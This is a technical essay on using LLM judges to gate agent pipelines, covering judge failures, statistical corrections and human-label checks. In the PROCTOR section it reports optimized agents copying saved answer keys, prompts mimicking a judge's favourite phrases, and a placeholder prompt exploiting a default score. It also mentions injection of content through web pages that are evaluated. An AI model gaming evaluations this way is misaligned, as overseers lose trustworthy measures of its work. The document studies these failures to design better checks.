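Ray chose several of the Agent Capsules defaults by judge score. One default passes each agent only the previous agent's output, instead of everything written so far. This change raised the score by 0.033 on due diligence and lowered it by 0.029 on code review. With a threshold of 0.030, Ray counts the first difference as a gain and the second as noise, although they are almost the same size. A gain of 0.089 with Haiku on a third pipeline is better evidence for the new default. Ray also requires a change to pass on at least two pipelines before it becomes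 a default. This is a sensible protection against noise, but it protects less against bias, because the same judge may have the same preference on both pipelines.

### What happened when an optimizer pursued the score

The pressure is much stronger when a program rewrites prompts to raise a score. Wahi ran such programs for months on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality, and developed a system called PROCTOR to control them. The paper counts eleven ways in which the evaluation failed, although its numbered list has twelve:

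| Source of the failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Judge | It gave high scores to well-styled code with serious defects |
| Judge | It failed an agent for flagging an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon |
| Judge | It rejected a correct explanation that lacked an expected phrase |
| Judge | It gave a score first and then made up reasons for it |
| Scoring program | It silently gave unreadable replies a default score |
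| Scoring program | It crashed on correct answers in an unexpected format |
| Scoring program | It failed correct quotations that left out standard wording |
| Labels | An import bug marked contract violations as compliant |
| Labels | One test case demanded that the agent flag a full stop as a fatal violation |
| Optimization | Agents found saved answer keys and copied them |
| Optimization | A prompt imitated the judge's favorite phrases |
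| Optimization | A judge prompt fitted a small sample much better than the full set |

Only four of these are faults in the judge itself, so a better judge would leave most of the list untouched.

An optimizer that was supposed to improve a judge's prompt instead replaced the prompt's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it gave each one the default score of 3 out of 5. Because most of the reference scores were near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the placeholder prompt as the best candidate, and a person noticed the problem later.

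In another case, the optimizer instructed an agent to wrap its explanations in phrases that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Held-out test cases would probably not have exposed this, because the same judge would score those phrases highly there too.

The agent got a perfect score on 47 contract cases by copying the answer keys. Without access to files and saved results, it passed 32. The impossible case about the full stop exposed the cheating, because no honest agent would pass it. PROCTOR now includes such cases deliberately, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

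The label bug also made an agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like mistakes, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Wahi also tried to fix a judge by rewriting its scoring guide, but four rounds of changes brought no clear improvement. When the judge then had to write its reasons before the score, exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% (23 of 54) to 51.9% (28 of 54). Wahi calls this the only reliable gain, but the judge had already matched 25 scores with its original prompt. In addition, 39 of the 54 reference scores came from a model calibrated on human scores. Asking for reasons first adds little overhead and seems worth doing, but these results are weak evidence that it helps.

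### The failures PROCTOR did not prevent

Wahi demotes the judge "from oracle to advisor". In PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures and another drafts a change to the prompt. Fixed checks then look for faults such as too many new examples or a broken output format. If the draft passes, an LLM judge called the Teacher reviews it, but the Teacher can't overrule a rejection by the fixed checks. A coordinator applies the change, reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

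In about fifty rounds, PROCTOR logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six involved changes that the Teacher had approved but that rerunning the tests, and nothing else, showed had made results worse. One of these changes cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two more rejections occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples while the fixed check allowed one. The log also lists the empty prompt as a rejection, which conflicts with Wahi's account that the system promoted it and a person caught it.

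Wahi acknowledges several unsolved problems. Three kinds of failure have no fixed check, including the judge's errors in rating severity and its requirement for certain wording. The optimizer gets up to three attempts to pass the Teacher's review and retains earlier objections, so it may learn to get approval without improving the prompt. The fixed checks also catch only the failures that someone thought to list.

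The final test has another gap. For free-form contract work, an LLM judge decides whether each answer passes, so a prompt that exploits the judge would raise the pass rate and be kept. The judge therefore has more influence than the word "advisor" suggests.

Agent Capsules optimizes less against its judge's score because it chooses among four modes and does not write new prompts. Developers can still optimize against the score themselves if they keep adjusting prompts until the pipeline passes.

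An attacker can also manipulate a judge through the content it evaluates, as Al Masoud and colleagues describe. Due diligence agents read web pages that the target company may control, and text from those pages can end up in the report. If someone outside the team would benefit from a pass, the judge's score should not be the only check.

### Limiting what the judge may overrule

Zhang and colleagues accept that the judge will make mistakes and limit what those mistakes can change. In their example, a model has to name the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. It reasons that Qatar was the host and that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, so it answers Dubai. The answer follows from the reasoning and the text reads well, but the capital is Doha. A single quality score can be high because the logic is valid, which hides the factual error.

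For questions with source documents, the judge may overrule the majority only if its choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority's answer does not. If neither appears but a repaired answer from a separate check does, the rule uses the repaired answer. Otherwise, the majority answer stands.

If most candidates say Doha and the documents mention Doha, the judge can't replace it with Dubai. The rule could still fail if the documents mentioned only Dubai, because it checks whether a word is present, not whether that word answers the question. It also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the source.

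The table shows the share of exactly right answers on HotpotQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | First candidate | Majority | Judge decides | Restricted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 questions | 55.4% | 55.8% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| HotpotQA, 300 questions | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA, 30 new questions | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |

The researchers fixed the rule before running the last test. The judge alone got three questions right, the majority got six, and the restricted rule got eight. The restricted rule never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. It kept the majority answer on 22 questions, used the judge's choice on four, and used a repaired answer on four.

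A gap of three questions could easily be chance. The judge was also a small model (7 billion parameters) with its reasoning mode turned off, so the result is weak evidence of how Opus or GPT-4o would do. It does show that a judge with full authority can do worse than a simple vote.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to the limit on the judge, but that can't be right for GSM8K, where their rule doesn't use the judge's choice. The rule takes a separately derived answer if that answer passes a check, and the majority answer otherwise. The GSM8K gain is therefore evidence for deriving the answer again, and the 1.4-point advantage over the judge could be due to chance.

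The same idea would suit a compound pipeline. A program could first check that the research agents used their tools and that every figure in the report appears in a source. If either check failed, the work would go to fine mode regardless of the judge's score. The judge could still reject a report that passed both checks.

### Comparing the judge with a constant choice

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating*, suggest testing whether a judge that chooses between models does better than always picking the same model. If it doesn't, the team can save the cost of the judge.

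The researchers tried this on BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering competition, with answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. On short factual questions, the judge's choices scored 0.672 and the best single model scored 0.678, on a measure that rewards placing the right answer near the top of a list. On summaries, the judge's choices scored 0.459 and the best single model 0.465, on a measure of phrases shared with a reference text. They stopped using the judge for both tasks.

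These gaps are tiny, and the constant choice was picked in hindsight as the best of three models on the same questions. But the judge added cost without producing the gain needed to justify it.

The constant choices for Agent Capsules are to run everything in fine mode or everything in one compound tier. In the DSPy comparison, the gated system beat fine mode but not sequential mode, although the test was too short to fill the rolling window. Because the scores come from the gate's own judge, a win would not show that the judge is right, though a loss still counts against the gate. Checking the judge requires reference answers, as in BioASQ, or human labels.

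### When a flawed judge is still worth using

A team can still use a judge despite these limitations. Wahi keeps LLM judges because no other method can evaluate meaning at scale, and even a mediocre judge can be worth using.

Suppose a report costs $0.20 in compound mode and $0.40 in fine mode, and that 10% of compound reports and 2% of fine ones are bad. A judge that costs $0.014 per report catches 60% of the bad compound reports and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The pipeline reruns flagged reports in fine mode. Out of 1,000 reports, it reruns 150, and 43 bad reports reach customers, compared with 100 without the judge. The table gives the total cost of 1,000 reports, including the harm from bad ones.

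| Cost of one bad report | Compound, no judge | Compound with judge | Always fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $250 | $296 | $410 |
| $3 | $500 | $403 | $460 |
| $20 | $2,200 | $1,134 | $800 |

The judge is the best option when a bad report costs between about $1.30 and $5.50. Below that range, errors cost too little to justify checking for them. Above it, using the judge is still much better than running compound mode with no check, but the errors it misses are too expensive. A misleading due diligence report would probably cost far more than $5.50, so these figures favor fine mode for due diligence.

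A flawed judge is also more useful for comparisons than for absolute scores, because general leniency cancels out. In Ray's code-review test, for example, the same judge scored the same working model with and without escalation, so neither leniency nor family preference is likely to explain the large gain. Small gaps are less trustworthy, because merged reports may differ in length or style in ways that affect the judge's score.

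The benefit also depends on the fallback. If fine mode failed on 40% of the flagged reports, 60 of the 150 second runs would be bad. With the 40 bad reports that the judge missed, the total would be 100, the same as with no judge, and the team would have spent an extra $74.

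## Checking the judge against human labels

The value of a flawed judge depends on how many bad reports it catches and how many good ones it flags. A team can estimate both by having people label a sample of reports as good or bad without seeing the judge's scores. Ray's reliability test can't provide these estimates because it only measured whether the judge repeated its own scores.

### Error rates at a chosen cut-off

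The detection rate is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge flags as bad. The false-positive rate is the share of truly good outputs that it flags as bad. Both depend on the cut-off, the score below which the judge flags an output. In this invented example, people label 50 reports as bad and 150 as good.

| Cut-off | Bad reports flagged | Good reports flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
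|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 25 of 50 | 3 of 150 | 50% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 40 of 50 | 15 of 150 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 94% | 40% | 0.54 |

Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags good and bad reports equally often has a J of 0. The cut-off with the highest J is not always the best one, because J doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is or how common bad reports are.

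Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and the human label match, is a poor substitute for these rates when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are bad. The table compares the judge at a cut-off of 0.75 with a judge that passes every report.

| Judge | Bad reports flagged | Good reports flagged | Agreement | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 0 |
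| Cut-off of 0.75 | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 89.8% | 0.70 |

The useless judge agrees with people more often. Something similar happened in Maiorano's study of a release gate, where one reviewer agreed with the gate on 63.3% of 60 responses. The published figures imply that the gate had flagged 2 of the 6 responses this reviewer rejected and 18 of the 54 that the reviewer accepted. Both shares are a third, so J was 0. (Most of the flagged responses were too slow, which the reviewer couldn't see from the text.)

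### Choosing which reports to label

The estimated rates can be quite uncertain. If the judge catches 40 of 50 bad reports, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 8 of 10, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. When 5% of reports are bad, a random sample of 200 contains about ten bad ones, so a team may want to add more bad reports to the sample.

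If people label only the reports that the judge has flagged, the judge will appear to catch every bad report, because the ones it missed never get a label. Testing the judge on deliberately damaged reports avoids this problem, but these may be easier to spot than natural failures.

Reports that score near the floor are also worth labeling, since a small change to the floor affects only them. But labeling only those would miss bad reports with high scores, such as a fluent report on the wrong company that scores 0.90. A team can label reports both near the floor and elsewhere if it weights the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports score near the floor, and people label 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. Each labeled report near the floor then represents two reports, and each labeled report elsewhere represents 18. If people find ten bad reports near the floor and one elsewhere, the estimate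 is 20 + 18 = 38 bad reports, or 3.8%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 11%.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of reports that a judge flags is usually not the share that are bad. The judge flags some bad reports and some good ones, so

flagged rate = detection rate × failure rate + false-positive rate × (1 − failure rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives

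flagged rate = false-positive rate + J × failure rate

and solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. (They treat a correct answer as the "positive" result, so their "specificity" is the detection rate here.)

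At the cut-off of 0.65, the judge catches 50% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good reports. If it flags 10% of all reports, the estimated failure rate is (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 16.7%. A team that used the flagged rate as the failure rate would greatly underestimate how often the pipeline fails. The flagged rate can also be too high. With a true failure rate of 1%, this judge would flag about 2.5% of reports, most of them good.

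The corrected figure needs a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both the judged reports and the labels, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for it. With 1,000 judged reports and the 200 labels above, the 95% interval around 16.7% runs from about 9% to 24%. Judging a million reports would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two model responses. They used 10% of the human votes to measure the errors of GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, and the rest to check the judge's estimates of how often each of six models won. The raw estimates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide,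 too wide to be much help in enforcing a limit of a few percent.

### Testing whether failures are below a limit

A gate often needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the pipeline fails less than 10% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) provides a test that accounts for the judge's errors and for uncertainty about how large those errors are.

The test first converts the tolerated failure rate *a* into the flagged rate that the judge would report at exactly that limit:

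c = F + J × a

F is the false-positive rate. The test then subtracts a safety margin:

threshold = c − 1.645 × √[c(1 − c)/n + a² × D(1 − D)/b + (1 − a)² × F(1 − F)/g]

D is the detection rate, n is the number of judged outputs, and b and g are the numbers of labeled bad and good outputs. With the value 1.645, a pipeline exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of being approved. The first term under the square root accounts for chance variation in the judged outputs, and the other two account for uncertainty about D and F.

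If the tolerated failure rate is 10% and the judge has D = 0.80 and F = 0.10 at a cut-off of 0.75, the converted rate is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.17. With 1,000 judged outputs, 50 labeled bad and 150 labeled good, the three terms are 0.000141, 0.000032 and 0.000486. The square root of their sum is 0.0257, so the threshold is 0.17 − 1.645 × 0.0257, or about 0.128. The pipeline passes if the judge flags fewer than 12.8% of its outputs.

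A flagged rate of 12.8% corresponds to an estimated failure rate of only 4.0%, so a pipeline's estimated failure rate must be far below the 10% limit for it to pass.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on two sets of online comments, where small models detected toxic or hateful language, and on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts for testing whether answers are safe. The test kept wrongful approvals at about 5%. With reliable judges, it approved acceptable models considerably more often than a test that used only human labels. A version given the judge's exact error rates did better still, which shows how much performance the test loses when it estimates those rates from a small sample.

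The 5% figure is approximate and less reliable when there are very few labels or failures. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and run the test, because this makes it too easy to approve a bad pipeline.

### When human labels alone do better

The team in the example could ignore the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen reports. With the same 10% limit on the failure rate and 5% significance level, the pipeline would pass if people rejected fewer than about 6.5% of the reports. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this test roughly 80% of the time, compared with only about 39% for the test that uses the judge.

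The judge does worse because the result depends heavily on its false-positive rate, which the team estimated from only 150 good reports. With unlimited judged reports, the threshold would rise only from 12.8% to 13.3%. With 1,500 labeled good reports instead of 150, it would rise to 14.6%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 6.5%. The team would need more than 1,500 labels to match 200 random labels used alone.

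Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps. If the labels are a random sample, the number of judged outputs is large and R is the true failure rate, the judge improves the test only if

J² > [a² × D(1 − D)/R + (1 − a)² × F(1 − F)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

When failures are rare, only a very good judge meets the condition. With R = 0.05, the right side is 2.29 for the judge in the example and J² is only 0.49, so that judge fails. A judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of good outputs would narrowly pass, with a J² of 0.77 and a right side of 0.73.

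Lee and colleagues found that, on Chatbot Arena, combining human labels with scores from any of their seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave no more precise an estimate than the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini's scores made the estimate more precise.

The judge can still be useful in a live gate, because a system can't use 200 human labels to decide which of today's thousand reports to hold back. But to certify a pipeline's overall failure rate, a team should check whether the judge adds any information to the labels it already has.

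### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources differently. It starts with the human labels and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky sample. For failure rates, the version known as PPI++ is

estimate = labeled failure rate + λ × (flagged rate on all judged outputs − flagged rate on the labeled outputs)

Suppose people reject 12% of 200 randomly chosen reports. The judge flags 18.5% of those reports but only 17% of a much larger set. The labeled sample was probably a little worse than usual, so the estimated rejection rate should be lower than 12%. Weighting the 1.5-point difference by λ = 0.45 gives 12% − 0.45 × 1.5%, or 11.3%.

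The method sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise. For a judge with D = 0.80 and F = 0.10 and a true failure rate of 10%, that value is about 0.45. If the team has many more judged reports than labeled ones, 200 labels with the judge give about as much precision as 290 without it. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels, which is why a poor judge adds little but also does little harm.

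Feng and colleagues found in their experiments that tests based on this approach usually approved more of the acceptable models than their own tests did. They still prefer to model the judge's error rates explicitly, because this shows a team what is wrong with its judge.

PPI++ needs labels from the system and mix of tasks that the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues found that basic prediction-powered inference became biased when the failure rate in the labeled set differed from the rate in the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction did not, as long as the judge's two error rates stayed the same. The correction therefore suits a labeled sample that overrepresents bad reports, while prediction-powered inference suits a random sample of live reports.

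### Why systems may need separate calibration

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies errors in the flagged rate. If the flagged rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected failure rate is off by 1.4 points when J is 0.70 and by 10 points when J is 0.10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the judge's error rates on one system's outputs and reusing them for another can reverse a comparison between the two. Reusing the rates halves the labeling, but the judge may detect a larger share of one system's mistakes than of the other's.

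Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 | −33.0 |
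| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of −49.3 to −19.4. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Separate calibration removed the confident error, but its interval, −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

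In the mathematics result, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models, so sharing the calibration looked reasonable. But the shared correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. A significant difference in J is a reason not to share a calibration, but sharing can still give the wrong result when the test finds no such difference.

Fine and compound modes may have the same problem, though this is an inference, since Fiedler compared different models, not different ways of running one pipeline. The modes' outputs do differ in length. In Ray's LangGraph comparison, compound mode produced 23% fewer output tokens than fine mode, and in the DSPy comparison, sequential mode produced 83% more. Merged calls can also replace researched facts with plausible text, which may be harder for a judge to catch.

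Suppose fine mode fails 10% of the time, and the judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% on its reports. The judge then flags 17% of fine-mode reports. Compound mode fails 16% of the time, but the judge catches only half of those failures, so with the same false-positive rate it flags 16.4% of compound-mode reports. If the team corrects both figures using fine mode's rates, compound mode appears to fail only 9.1% of the time and looks better than fine mode.

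A team should label reports from both modes before trusting a small difference between the modes. The compound tiers may also need separate samples, because two-phase and sequential runs preserve tool use, while standard runs may not.

### When the labelers disagree

Human labels also contain errors, which matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of reports are bad and a labeler is right 95% of the time on both good and bad ones. Out of 1,000 reports, the labeler marks about 48 bad reports and 48 good ones as bad. A perfect judge would flag only the bad half of these, so its measured detection rate would be 50%.

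It helps to have a second person reread every report labeled bad, along with a sample of the others. Rereading only the reports where the judge and the labeler disagree would favor the judge, because nobody would notice the mistakes they share.

Sometimes there is no obvious error, and people simply have different standards. Maiorano's two reviewers agreed on 83.3% of the 60 responses, which sounds good. But the published figures imply that one rejected 12 responses and the other six, and that only four were on both lists. The study's LLM judge therefore looks quite different depending on whose labels count:

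| Reference | Bad responses flagged | Good responses flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 8 of 12 | 8 of 48 | 0.50 |
| Second reviewer | 3 of 6 | 13 of 54 | 0.26 |

The correction formulas assume that each output has one true label, so they can't correct for an unclear standard. If experts disagree this much about what makes a due diligence report unacceptable, the team should rewrite its criteria before collecting more labels.

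### Sending uncertain cases to people

A gate can also accept the judge's clear verdicts and send doubtful cases to a person. *Conformal prediction* is one way to identify them. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it to put an interval around a judge's rating and treats the interval's width as a measure of uncertainty. The method needs a separate set of human ratings but doesn't require retraining the judge.

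In a simple version, people score 200 reports from 0 to 1, and the team measures the gap between each human score and the judge's score. Suppose 90% of the gaps are at most 0.12. The team then puts an interval of ±0.12 around each new judge score. If the new reports resemble the labeled ones, about 90% of these intervals should contain the score a person would give.

With a floor of 0.75, a report that scores 0.90 has an interval of 0.78 to 1.00 and passes. One that scores 0.60 has an interval of 0.48 to 0.72 and goes to the fallback. Any report that scores between 0.63 and 0.87 could be on either side of the floor, so a person should read it. If the pipeline's scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.06, people would have to read about 88% of its reports. The method is practical only if the judge tracks human scores closely or most reports score far from the floor.

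The 90% is also an average over all reports, so the rate for accepted reports may differ. Selective methods address this by limiting the error rate among the verdicts they accept. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two such methods for pairwise comparisons, Trust or Escalate and *SCOPE* (2026), which both guarantee a level of agreement with people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* seeks similar guarantees for factual evaluation, which is closer to what a due diligence judge does. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows several candidate responses to a shortlist that probably contains the one people would prefer. It then picks a winner only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

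A team can apply the same principle to single scores. To show with 95% confidence that at most 2% of reports scoring above 0.90 are bad, it needs people to check about 150 randomly chosen reports from that range and accept them all. The team must choose the 0.90 cut-off before seeing those labels, because trying several cut-offs and keeping the best would weaken the guarantee.

### Routine checks after launch

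*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes regular human checks at Netflix. The system writes short explanations of why a member might like a title, and judges block those that fail any of three essential criteria. Before launch, the team built a benchmark of about 900 labeled explanations, 54% of them failures. It kept passes and failures nearly balanced to measure detection well, so failures are much more common in the benchmark than in live output.

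During a five-week test, human raters labeled about 300 explanations a week, including some that the judges had rejected. At least three raters labeled each explanation, and the majority label became the reference. The team scored the judge and each rater against that reference. The team would raise an alert if the judge fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, including the detection rate.

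For example, if three raters have detection rates of 94%, 88% and 82%, their average is 88% and the standard deviation is 6 points, so the judge must reach 76%, two standard deviations below the average. This rule adapts to difficult weeks, but it can become too lenient. If the raters score 90%, 75% and 60%, the judge has to reach only 45%. A standard deviation from three raters is also a very rough estimate. Teams using this rule should add a fixed minimum, based on how many missed failures they can tolerate.

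The judge stayed within the limit every week, so the test did not show how well the alarm would work in a real decline. The human reviews were still useful because raters found misleading comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags, and explanations that passed every criterion but were confusing. Agreement figures might not reveal such problems, because the criteria had gaps.

Kong and colleagues also check whether the judge rejects an output for the right reason. The reason matters because Netflix's system sends it back to the writing model, which gets up to three more attempts. Retries also give bad outputs more chances to pass. If the judge catches 80% of failures and all four drafts are bad, there is a 59% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.8⁴), assuming the judge's errors are independent. The real figure is probably lower, since a judge that catches a fault once will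 often catch it again.

Fresh labels are necessary even if nobody changes the judge. *PromptOps* tested this on conversations between customers and shopping chatbots, which people rated from 1 to 5. In one setup, a program repeatedly rewrote a GPT-5.4-nano judge's scoring guide to match past human ratings. The judge's typical error was 0.38 points, less than half that of an untuned prompt, just before the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. Just after the change, the error rose to 0.67 points, about 8% higher than the untuned prompt's. After further updates, it had fallen to 0.48 by the end.

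The tuned guide may have become too specialized for the earlier conversations, though the experiment did not establish the cause. Updating the prompt soon after errors rose generally worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. But the judge in the experiment received error-free human ratings immediately, while a real team would have to wait for its labelers.

Netflix's schedule would take too much reading time for due diligence reports. If each report took an hour to read, reading 300 reports three times each would take 900 hours a week. Labeling 20 random reports a week, with one reader each, would take 20 hours a week and produce 200 labels in ten weeks. That is enough to notice a large change in the failure rate, but at a failure rate of 5%, only about ten of those reports would be bad, too few to measure the judge's detection rate well.
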